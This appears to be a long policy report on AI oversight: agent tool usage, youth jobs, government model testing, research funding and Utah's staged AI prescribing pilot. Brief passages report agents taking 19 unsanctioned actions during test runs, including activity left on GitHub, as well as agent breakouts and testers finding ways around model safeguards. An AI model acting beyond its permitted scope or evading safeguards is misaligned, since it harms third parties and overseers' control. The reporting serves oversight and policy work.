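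Effects on policy are harder to attribute. The UK institute warned in its November letter, quoted in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but stressed that this was highly uncertain. The next day the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and four principles for an international agreement. But he had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*), and he had promised in September to put AI at the top of Britain's agenda for the G20 group of large economies. The letter probably affected the timing of the announcement more than the direction of policy.

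Scientific panels work more slowly. The February edition of the International AI Safety Report came out months before the summer's agent breakouts. The report had addressed this problem in autumn 2025 with two short updates between editions, and a yearly panel should do that routinely. The UN panel also faces political opposition. The United States, home to most frontier developers, voted against appointing its members, even though they serve in a personal capacity and no more than two may come from one country.

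### Counting the tools that agents use

A body that watches how people use AI can sometimes start without any company's permission. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, studied the tools that programmers publish for AI agents. A tool lets an agent do something outside its own text, such as read a calendar, control a web browser or send money. Most large developers support a common standard for connecting tools, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and programmers package tools in programs called MCP servers. The study had four steps:

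1. Stein searched GitHub and a registry called Smithery and found 73,338 possible servers. Filtering left 19,388, with 177,436 tools between them.
2. A language model sorted the tools by the kind of work they support, and by whether they read information, analyse it or take action.
3. Fourteen people with master's degrees or doctorates each labelled 100 tools, to check the language model's work.
4. Download counts served as a rough measure of use. They were available for only a fifth of the servers.

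The number of public tools rose from about 4,900 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026, and monthly downloads rose from 80,000 to 14 million. Software and IT work accounted for 67 per cent of the tools and 90 per cent of server downloads. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27 to 65 per cent of estimated use. The number of servers able to make payments rose from 47 to 1,578 in just over a year. Many of these servers were for cryptocurrencies, where a mistaken transfer may be impossible to reverse. In other high-stakes occupations, tools mostly did the less risky parts of the job. Medical tools, for example, processed images but did not authorise prescriptions.

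The 65 per cent figure is a rough measure of use, because Stein counted each download of a server as one use of every tool on it. Suppose people download a browser-control server with 20 action tools 1,000 times, and a search server with one reading tool 10,000 times. Action tools would make up two-thirds of the counted use (20,000 out of 30,000), although people downloaded the search server ten times as often. Part of the measured shift toward action could therefore come from popular servers offering more tools. A real shift is still plausible, since browser and computer control drove much of the growth, but confirming its size would require a log of actual tool calls.

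The check by human labellers is also weaker than it looks. They agreed with the language model about the kind of work each tool is for 78 per cent of the time, but two-thirds of the tools are for software, so random labelling in the right proportions would produce agreement about half the time. Labels for whether a tool reads, analyses or acts were more reliable.

The study leaves out tools that companies keep private and those already built into chatbots, and it probably overrepresents programmers. Its largest limitation, which is growing, is that a public listing doesn't show how agents use a general-purpose tool. A tool for sending cryptocurrency has an obvious purpose, but a browser tool could be used to book a train or empty a bank account. If agents increasingly use browsers, or write their own tools when they need them, public lists of tools will become less useful for tracking what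 agents do.

The method works best as an early warning. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic offered one in its own chatbot and eight months before OpenAI did. According to the AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, the project is part of a collaboration with the Bank of England. This divides the work sensibly. The institute can see that payment tools are multiplying, and a financial regulator can then ask banks what share of payments agents start, in which markets they do so, and whether many agents tend to move money at the same time.

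### Whether AI is costing young people jobs

Labour-market monitoring has the opposite problem, because governments have excellent records of jobs but poor records of AI use. Three studies from 2026 seem to disagree as a result. *No Widespread Displacement*, by the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* notes that youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

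Some of the disagreement arises because hiring and headcount are different measures. Suppose a company has 100 young employees, and 20 normally leave and are replaced each year. If ten of those 20 stay because the job market is weak, the company hires only ten replacements, so its hiring halves while its headcount stays at 100. Both French results could therefore be true, whether or not AI had any effect.

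The rest is harder to resolve because exposure describes what AI could do in an occupation, not what employers use it for. Software companies are highly exposed, but they also hired heavily during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates at about the time ChatGPT appeared. Canada's fall in less exposed jobs suggests that something besides AI was reducing youth hiring there, though AI may also have contributed.

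A statistics office could make much more progress by linking two sets of records. For each employer and occupation, it would need the date when staff began using AI, how many use it, for which tasks, and how much work it does. It would then match these with payroll records of hires, departures, age and type of contract. The two explanations predict different patterns:

| In the linked records | If AI is reducing junior jobs | If something else is |
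|---|---|---|
| Timing | Junior hiring drops after each employer's own start date | It drops at the same time at early users, late users and non-users |
| Type of work | The drop is largest where AI does most of the work | It is similar across jobs at the same employer |
| Experience | Employers hire fewer juniors for each experienced worker | Hiring falls at every level of experience |

If junior hiring fell by 30 per cent at employers that use AI and by 20 per cent at similar ones that don't, AI might explain the ten-point difference, but not the whole fall. It may not explain even that difference, because a company already planning to shrink may buy AI to help it do so. Analysts should check whether the two groups were hiring at similar rates before the first group adopted AI. Better still, a large employer could introduce AI at randomly chosen offices first, so that analysts can compare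 them with the rest.

Asking managers whether they use AI is a poor substitute for AI developers' billing records, which would show how much each business buys. When the US Census Bureau widened its question in late 2025 from using AI to produce goods or services to using it in any business function, the share of firms answering yes rose from roughly 10 to roughly 17 per cent. Managers also may not know about employees who use personal accounts. Many statistics offices already have the legal power and the confidentiality rules to combine billing records with payrolls. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises £10 million a year for understanding how AI will reshape jobs, and part of that money could pay for combining the records.

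### Testing that only the government sees

An American executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Then, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an analysis in Lawfare, describes the result as licensing in practice. Other companies may not feel free to decline a voluntary test after seeing Anthropic lose its best models for nearly three weeks.

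The administration has also decided which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). In early November it was still refusing to release information about the testing framework, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026).

Secret test results can help a government protect its own networks and persuade a developer to fix a flaw, but they can't help a hospital decide whether to give an AI agent access to its patient records. Suppose officials find a flaw that would cost each of 1,000 businesses an average of $10,000, and each business could avoid the loss with a $2,000 precaution. A warning would save them $8 million in total. If the results stay secret, the businesses save nothing unless the developer fixes the flaw.

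Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the testers' work. If officials delay a model, outsiders cannot tell whether it failed a good test, failed a bad one or belonged to a company the government had come to dislike. A government that finds a new way to break into computers may also want to use it. The United States has a published procedure for deciding whether agencies should disclose or keep a flaw in ordinary software, and AI testing needs a similar one.

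Weapon recipes and exact test questions should stay secret, but publishing who runs the tests, which dangers they cover, what counts as failing and how a company can appeal would give an attacker little help.

### Legal powers or goodwill

The UK's testing institute has come far by relying on goodwill, but it can lose access to models quickly because it has no legal power to make companies share them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The administration reversed the request in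 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The interruption lasted 17 days.

Companies can also decide on their own not to submit models for testing. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic had done so twice in a month.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. It listed the lack of statutory access among ten gaps in British law. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, wants a dedicated regulator that can compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research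 group* (2026). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has defended the voluntary system without ruling out a law, as eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports.

Britain's position is typical. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions and found that almost none of the evaluation bodies there has the power to act on its findings, and that only the EU legally requires model developers to carry out evaluations.

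A British statute could have changed the White House's calculation in the September dispute. If no company could sell a new model in Britain until the institute had tested it for, say, 14 days, a request to withhold models would also have delayed American companies' sales there. The statute would not have settled the dispute, because the companies would have faced conflicting demands from two governments. Such a rule might also mean that British users get some models late, or not at all.

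Developers who cooperate voluntarily may give deeper access than a law would require. The AI Security Institute, for example, has run cyber tests on models with the developers' protective filters switched off. The best arrangement is probably a law that guarantees a minimum of access to the finished model and leaves anything further to agreement. If the institute then fell out with a developer, it could lose the additional access but still do its core work.

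### What a testing body should publish

When asked in January 2026 which developers had given the institute early access, the British government replied that it does not give a "running commentary" on testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Details therefore emerge by chance. In a Lords exchange published as Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a peer said that the institute had found ways around the safeguards of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos, and that Anthropic had gone ahead with a release anyway. The bypass alone is weak evidence against Anthropic, because in 2025 the institute reported finding ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. To judge the release, readers would need to know how much effort the bypass took and what Anthropic fixed beforehand.

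The institute's account of its own mistakes is a better model. Its agents took the 19 unsanctioned actions in July 2026, during 122 test runs for which the testers deliberately allowed internet access. The institute told GitHub about the activity that occurred there and helped remove what an agent had left behind. It also published what happened.

A standing rule could require a short statement within 30 days of each model's release. It would name the model, the dates of testing, the kind of access, the dangers tested for and any serious problem still open at release. The institute, not the developer, should decide what to leave out. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained in November that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence. Parliament should also be able to question the testers promptly. In September the committee wrote to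 the institute's director that it had been waiting almost two months for its meeting request to be confirmed (Business and Trade Committee, 2026).

### Ministers, hiring and changes of government

The institute is a directorate of a government department, so its leaders can reach ministers quickly and ministers can redirect its work. In February 2025 the technology secretary changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told MPs in a letter that the new name better reflected its focus on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Because ministers can direct the institute towards security, another body is needed to study discrimination or lost jobs.

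The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it CAISI and gave it the additional task of guarding American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. CAISI can still test models competently, but this task gives foreign readers a reason to discount its reassurances about American products.

Britain has had more continuity. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up the institute in 2023, its Labour successors kept it, and Burnham publicly credited Sunak for it. This depended on agreement between the parties, because no statute protects the institute. A law could give its director a fixed term, and give the institute a multi-year budget and a duty to publish. The institute's open testing software, Inspect, also helps, because several other national institutes use it and could continue some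 of the UK institute's work if a government closed the institute.

Hiring is the hardest of these choices to settle by law. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the institute has attracted leading specialists despite paying less than private companies. Early access to unreleased models probably helps attract them, so if the institute lost that access, it could lose staff as well as evidence. A new institute in a country without such access might do better to hire economists and statisticians and start by monitoring how AI is used.

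### The charge of capture

Critics have several reasons to suspect that public testers will go easy on the industry. The testers need companies' permission to do their work, and many of the best job candidates have worked for those companies or hope to. The government also has financial ties to the industry. HM Treasury's plan gives £100 million to a new AI laboratory for biosecurity, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee has raised concerns about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, taking a global lobbying role.

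None of this shows that the institute has softened a finding, and its July disclosure embarrassed Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies it depends on. The November letter is weaker evidence of independence, because not every developer would have wanted to suppress a warning about the speed of progress. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been calling on governments to slow frontier development since September.

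Banning anyone with industry experience would remove many of the people who know how to test a frontier model. More targeted rules would preserve more of that expertise. The institute could bar staff from testing a former employer's models for two years and exclude the people who negotiate access from writing the findings. It could also pay the ordinary price for computing and model use, and publish every case in which a company refused or delayed access.

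Another country's institute could also repeat a sample of the tests without seeing the first results. If British testers regularly rated a company's models as safer than French or Japanese testers did with the same software and access, Parliament would have a specific discrepancy to investigate.

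## Funding research on AI risks

Even a well-staffed public institute cannot study every AI risk, so governments also pay outside researchers. Companies spend far more on AI than governments do, but they have little reason to pay for some of the most useful studies.

### Why companies pay for too little

Suppose a $3 million study would show how to stop AI agents from sharing ways to cheat on tests. The finding would be worth $1 million to each of ten developers and $20 million to outsiders whose systems the agents might otherwise attack. The study would be worth ten times its cost in total, but a developer that paid for it alone would lose $2 million. The ten could split the bill, but each would do better by letting the other nine pay.

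Bengio and colleagues add that companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. The shortfall may also depend on a company's place in the supply chain. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that provides a language model to several competing firms that build products on it. In this model, competition generally leads those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may invest too little because it isn't paid for all the benefit its work creates.

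A company that studies its own product may also be paying for evidence that journalists and plaintiffs can use against it. Safety research also competes for computing power with customers and with work on the next model. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20 per cent of its computing power to a new safety team. ARI's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025) reports that OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later and that the team's leaders resigned. But *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) finds that extra computing power adds relatively little to safety progress if much of that progress happens without it. In that case, a public funder should spend more on salaries than on chips.

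Companies pay for safety research that improves their products. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five leading companies and six American universities. Company research increasingly focused on alignment (getting models to act as intended) and on testing before release. The review found large gaps in research on AI in healthcare and finance, and on persuasive or addictive features. A developer can sell a model that follows instructions better, whereas a study of chatbots in clinics mainly benefits patients. Public funding is therefore likely to add the most where harm appears after release and falls on someone other than the customer.

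### Industry money in universities

Hiscott's figure that 97 per cent of AI ethics faculty have ties to large technology companies comes from *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020). It includes past jobs and support during graduate study. For direct funding alone, the share was 58 per cent (19 of the 33 ethics researchers whose funding was known). Among all computer science professors at the same four universities (MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto), the share with direct funding was 52 per cent (77 of 149).

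Abdalla and Abdalla could not determine how another 118 professors were funded. The overall share would be 29 per cent if none of them had taken company money and 73 per cent if all of them had. The share among AI researchers in general was also 58 per cent, so the figures do not suggest that companies singled out ethicists.

The tobacco industry's funding of research shows why honest researchers are not enough protection against a funder's influence. In 1986 the American industry's research council boasted that it had spent more than $130 million on independent research, which had produced nearly 2,600 papers. Most of the money went to subjects other than the effects of smoking on health. Lawyers usually chose the projects, and they refused proposals that acknowledged nicotine was addictive but supported research into whether pet birds caused lung cancer. A scientist could use this money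 to do sound work on the biology of cancer and still help the industry draw attention away from the harms of smoking.

Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that the comparison between technology and tobacco companies is imperfect. Lawsuits exposed what the tobacco companies intended, but no similar record exists for technology companies. Most people also think technology companies have done more good than harm, which few would say of cigarettes.

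Research on social media offers closer evidence about how industry ties relate to what researchers study. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that half of the studies in top journals had ties to industry, most of them undisclosed. Studies with ties were less likely to focus on the effects of platform-wide features. Companies may have steered researchers away from that subject or preferred researchers who were already studying something else. Either way, policymakers would have less evidence about platforms' design.

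Industry-funded work is also cited more. Gnewuch (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity*, found that 12 per cent of industry-funded AI papers from 2018 to 2022 were highly cited, against 4 per cent of papers with other funding and 2 per cent of those with none. This may be because companies fund the strongest researchers. But an official who reads only the most cited papers will see a disproportionate amount of work that companies chose to fund.

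The main reply is that companies have the models, the computers and many of the experts. Abdalla and Abdalla concede that critical research is nearly impossible unless companies grant access to their systems. Refusing industry's money would also mean giving up large sums. Anthropic committed an initial $200 million to research on AI's effects on jobs and the economy, according to Huamani's *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs its AI* (2026). By comparison, the British government's October package included an extra £23 million (about $31 million) for research on AI's economic impact, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026).

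A government can accept company money and still keep companies out of choosing projects. The UK's Alignment Project, an international fund led by the AI Security Institute, partly does this. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the roughly £27 million in its first round, about a fifth, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The fund's advisory board includes a Google DeepMind scientist and Zico Kolter, who joined OpenAI's board in 2024. The government's announcement mentions Kolter's post at Carnegie Mellon University but not his OpenAI seat. This doesn't show that the fund favoured anyone, but the fund should publish such ties and keep people who have them out of decisions that affect the company concerned.

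### From a question to a usable answer

A funder should start with a decision that someone has to make. In October 2026 the British government said it would look at how companies could identify and report near misses, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Officials will need to know how many reports each possible definition of a near miss would produce. A research team could estimate this by applying three draft definitions to a month of logs from several developers. The officials might agree beforehand to require individual reports if the best definition would produce fewer than 2,000 a year, and only quarterly totals if it would produce more. If they would choose the same rule whatever the team found, the study's value of information would be low and the funder should spend the money elsewhere.

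*Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists to rate research areas by importance and by whether $10 million over two years would bring substantial improvements. Areas that score well on both are good candidates for ordinary grants. It recommends that governments also make larger, longer investments in important areas where $10 million would not be enough, such as the security of AI supply chains. These ratings help funders compare areas, but they don't show which decision a particular project would inform.

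The next choice is how to pay for the work.

| Instrument | Works best for | Common failure |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Questions where researchers know better than officials which method to use | Researchers favour what journals will publish |
| Prize | A goal that is easy to check and that many teams might reach | Only teams that can afford to lose take part |
| Contract | A specified measurement by a fixed date | Officials specify the wrong measurement |
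| Public institute | Repeated tests and secret material | Ministers change its priorities |
| Shared computing | Teams with good ideas but too few chips | Chips don't give access to closed models |

A prize would suit a contest to find hidden aims that the organisers had planted in a model, because they would know the answer, but it would be a poor fit for a study of AI's effect on hiring, where nobody could say which entry was right. For tests that governments will use for years, *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) recommends public institutes with legal protection from the companies they evaluate. It also recommends that these institutes pay enough to attract leading professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, as evaluators.

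Researchers who need a company's data should have an access agreement before the grant begins. If a project has 12 months of funding and the company takes five months to approve access, the researchers lose nearly half their time. The funder could negotiate one agreement for all its grant holders and start each grant on the day access begins. Free credits from companies are useful, but a funder that can afford to buy computing can keep a project going after a company loses interest.

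The grant should also guarantee researchers the right to publish, and let the funder decide whether to remove anything the developer objects to. Listing every study publicly at the start would make unwelcome results harder to hide, because readers could ask about any study whose results never appeared.

Funders should set aside money for replication from the start. Five per cent of the Alignment Project's £27 million would pay for 13 attempts at £100,000 each. Researchers should first repeat the studies that officials are about to rely on. They should also repeat them on newer models, because a safeguard that worked on one model may fail on its successor.

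### The public programmes

Britain has the most detailed set of public grants for AI risk research, though some of its programmes were single rounds.

| Programme | Amount | Subject | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Alignment Project | Over £27 million for about 60 projects | Keeping advanced AI under control | First grants in February 2026; no similar programme likely in 2026 |
| UK systemic safety grants | 20 grants of up to £200,000 | AI in workplaces, infrastructure and services | Awarded; larger grants promised in 2024 |
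| UK Challenge Fund | £5 million, in grants of up to £200,000 | Misuse and protection of critical systems | Launched in 2025 |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years from 2024 | Safety research, partly through the research organisation CIFAR | Also helps fund the UK Alignment Project |
| EU AI Office contracts | About €9 million, tendered in 2025 | Evaluating weapons, cyber and loss-of-control risks | Supports enforcement of the AI Act |
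| US Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million, announced in 2023 | Safety of systems that learn | Joint programme with private philanthropy |
| US National AI Research Resource | Computing, data and models from agencies and companies | AI research generally | Pilot since 2024; permanent operations planned in 2025 |

The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions and funded about one in 13 (Griffin, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*). In February the government promised a second round for the summer. The AI Security Institute now says on its page *The Alignment Project* that applications are closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects other academic grants. A university can't easily hire a research group for a programme that may not return. In October HM Treasury announced an extra £120 million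 for the institute. This could pay for more grants, but the announcement mentions testing, research and technical standards without setting aside a sum for outside researchers.

The Alignment Project, Britain's largest grant programme for research on AI risks, also funds a subject that companies already concentrate on. Independent teams may try methods that companies overlook, and the fund supports economists and mathematicians as well as computer scientists. Still, the much smaller systemic safety grants more closely match the gaps that Strauss and colleagues found.

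The AI Security Institute chose 20 projects for its systemic safety grants from over 300 applications. More than 150 outside reviewers narrowed the applications to 82, which an expert panel then assessed. *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* lists projects on the skills of workers who use automated systems, the use of language models in hospitals, and ways to investigate AI incidents. The institute promised "crucial insights" within 12 months. According to the original notice, the AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants*, larger proposals would follow. Before funding those, the institute should publish what each of the 20 projects found, including any that found nothing.

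Applicants to the Challenge Fund had to show that their research "would not otherwise occur without this funding". This condition is sensible because a grant for work a company would have paid for anyway produces no new evidence. The institute (AISI) also asked for a clear path to practical use. The figure for the fund's total comes from Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

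The American programmes depend on the budget of the National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of basic research in computer science. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting it by more than half, and Congress rejected most of the cut. Public computing programmes have fared better, partly because they help researchers in every field. Britain opened Isambard-AI, a large public supercomputer for AI, in 2025, and the EU gives researchers and start-ups time on its own machines. But a biologist using AI to design proteins and a team studying deception by AI compete for the same chips, so a government that wants risk research has to reserve some chips for it.

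### A levy on developers

A levy on AI companies could make research funding steadier and stop the companies from choosing whom to pay. New York will charge large frontier developers a share of the cost of its AI oversight office, according to the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. A government could fund research in the same way.

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that leading companies pay about 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. At the time, this would have been $10 million to $50 million for each company. The fund would choose and pay the assessors and rotate them between companies, so an assessor would not lose a client by publishing a bad result. Koivula and Tlaie cite the case of Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud at the energy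 company Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees.

The companies could still influence the fund as a group. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, to start the fund and an independent non-profit to run it, with advice from industry and civil society. Even compulsory payments can bring influence, as American drug regulation shows. Drug companies' fees cover much of the cost of reviewing new medicines, and every five years the regulator negotiates its performance goals, including review deadlines, with the industry. A legislature could reduce this risk by setting the AI levy itself and barring companies from the body that awards grants.

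A percentage levy also raises less money when companies cut their capital spending. Suppose it raises $200 million a year, and research then persuades governments to slow AI development, so that capital spending halves. The fund would lose $100 million a year just when governments most needed to use the extra time for research. New York's method avoids this by starting with the office's costs and dividing them among the companies, though each company's share rises if another leaves the market.

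Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, favour taxes as a steady source of money for oversight, partly because governments already know how to collect and audit them. In the United States, Congress can also pass major tax laws with a simple majority, whereas most other bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. But officials would have to decide how much of a data centre that serves both a search engine and a chatbot counts as AI, and a heavy tax might drive computing abroad. A levy as small as 0.05 per cent is unlikely to make companies relocate their data centres, so deciding what counts as AI is the harder problem for a research fund.

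ARI proposes a tax incentive for companies' own security research instead. The incentive would probably increase spending, but companies would still choose the research questions and could relabel ordinary product testing as safety work to claim the money. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that compulsory insurance through a jointly owned insurer could make companies share the cost of research, but describes public grants as essential. Neither arrangement would fund much research that the companies as a group did not want.

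### Judging a programme by its decisions

The tobacco industry's 2,600 papers show that the number of publications is a poor measure of a research programme. A funder could instead keep a public list that records, for each grant, the decision it was meant to inform, the official responsible, and what that official did with the result. A study that persuades a regulator to drop an unnecessary rule should count as much as one that leads to a new rule.

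The British government's trials of AI in cyber defence would do fairly well on such a list. They helped officials find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems, and the government then decided to extend the work. The list should also record what officials had planned before they saw the evidence, since they might have extended the trials anyway. Attackers might also never have used many of the vulnerabilities.

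Funders should give theoretical work more time. A mathematician studying how to prove that a model is safe may not affect any decision for ten years, so funders should judge such grants as a group and ask whether other researchers have built on them. They can judge applied projects sooner. For example, one of the 20 systemic safety grants went to Carl Macrae at the University of Nottingham to develop ways of investigating AI incidents and learning from them. The officials now working on near-miss reporting should be able to name something they took from that project or explain why it didn't help.

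## Turning evidence into decisions

A public list of decisions shows afterwards whether anyone used a study. Legislators can do more by deciding in advance what will happen when evidence arrives. Otherwise a regulator can answer every call for action for years by saying that it is still collecting reports, which is the kind of delay that tobacco companies once wanted.

### Commitments made in advance

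The firmest commitment is a threshold that triggers a response automatically, so that nobody has to decide during a crisis how bad things must get before acting. American stock exchanges, for example, halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent in a day, as it did four times in March 2020.

AI policy has few thresholds that trigger action. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should prompt an emergency response. The first thresholds will have to be partly guesses. The Future Society (2026) suggests pairing them with incident monitoring, which would supply the evidence to refine and enforce them.

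A badly chosen threshold can discourage companies from looking for problems. Suppose a safety review begins once a developer reports ten break-outs in a quarter. A developer that has reported nine then has a reason not to look for a tenth. A better trigger for the review would be a victim or outside tester finding a break-out that the developer missed.

Thresholds only cover dangers that someone anticipated, so a law also needs review dates. The yearly recommendations on SB 53's definitions are a weak form of review, because the legislature doesn't have to vote on them. An expiry date is a stronger form, for both permanent and provisional rules.

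A duty to respond is a milder option. When the NTSB, the American accident investigator, makes a recommendation to the transport secretary, the secretary has 90 days to say in writing whether the department will adopt it and, if not, why. An AI regulator could have 60 days after a serious report to announce an investigation, a rule change or no action, and to give its reasons. California has explained only why the Hugging Face attack did not need a report. If it had been under a duty to respond to public incidents as well as official reports, it would also have had to explain why the attack called for no action.

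### Utah's staged test of AI prescribing

Some rules loosen or tighten as results come in. In 2024, Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can adjust an existing rule for one product for a limited, supervised period. The office also recommends changes to state law based on what it learns, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

A pilot that began in October 2026 lets an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments from a short list of drugs applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

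A serious error here means a prescription that a physician would have refused as dangerous, for example because of an allergy. The table shows the chance that the physician sees at least one such error. It assumes that each patient gets one prescription, that the physician checks a sample of 20 each week, and that the physician recognises every error in the sample.

| True rate of serious errors | First 100 patients | Next 400 | One weekly sample of 20 | Weeks of sampling for a 95% chance |
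|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 95% | Over 99% | 46% | 5 |
| 1% | 63% | 98% | 18% | 15 |
| 0.5% | 39% | 87% | 10% | 30 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 33% | 2% | 150 |

A first stage without serious errors is therefore weak evidence, since the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. A clean record over all 500 patients lowers that limit to 0.6 per cent, provided the company has not changed the AI in the meantime. The weekly sample would need almost three years to have a good chance of detecting a serious-error rate of 0.1 per cent. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) sets the pilot's term at 12 months.

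Patients also face more risk as oversight loosens. In the first stage, the physician stops an error before the patient gets the drug. In the second stage, an error rate of 1 per cent would mean about four dangerous prescriptions before anyone reviewed them. If the AI then wrote 200 prescriptions a week, about two would contain serious errors. Reviewing a sample of 20 each week would miss nine out of ten of those errors.

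To choose a halting rule, the state has to say which error rates it would accept. Suppose it would tolerate one serious error in 500 patients but not one in 100. It could stop the loosening at the second serious error among the first 500 patients. This rule would fail to stop an AI with the unacceptable rate about 4 per cent of the time, and would stop an acceptable AI 26 per cent of the time. Waiting for a third error would reduce needless halts to 8 per cent but fail to stop the unacceptable AI 12 per cent of the time. The stricter rule is better here because a needless halt mostly takes up physicians' time.

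In the weekly stage, one serious error could bring back advance approval for the next 100 patients. An acceptable AI would trigger this about twice a year, and an unacceptable one after five or six weeks on average. Any serious injury should halt the pilot at once. A new version of the AI should go back to the first stage, because the old version's record is weak evidence of how the new one will perform.

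Utah should set such a rule at the start. Under the agreement, both Utah and Nolla must sign any amendment to Nolla's safety protocol, so the company could resist a stricter threshold after bad results. The agreement does give Nolla another reason to be careful, because it bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for physical harm from the AI's output.

An earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, more usefully counts cases by drug class. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class and then about 10 per cent at random, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a note by the law firm Dinsmore. Nolla's first 100 patients might include only ten who receive a particular drug, which is too few to learn much from.

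Utah has also had to respond to objections to the Doctronic pilot. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* describes an April 2026 letter in which the state's medical licensing board urged the state to suspend the pilot. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it. The state refused the next day because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. Officials said in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that they received detailed monthly reports and could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks.

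The answer was prompt and gave reasons, which is what a duty to respond is meant to produce. But it gave no figures for the benchmarks, so the board could not tell what result would change the state's position.

Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group, objects that such designs make human review occasional instead of continuous. The stages are meant to reduce review, because having a physician check everything saves little time. The objection is strong wherever too few checks remain to detect a decline in the AI's performance. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that in October the state approved three more health pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review.

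### Who should choose the threshold

Physicians can measure how often an AI makes a dangerous mistake, but their training doesn't settle whether one mistake in 500 is acceptable for a service that starts at $4.99 a month. A patient who has waited months for a dermatologist may accept more risk than a physician would, and a patient with several allergies may accept less. Physicians may also have a stake in the decision, because they could lose work to the AI.

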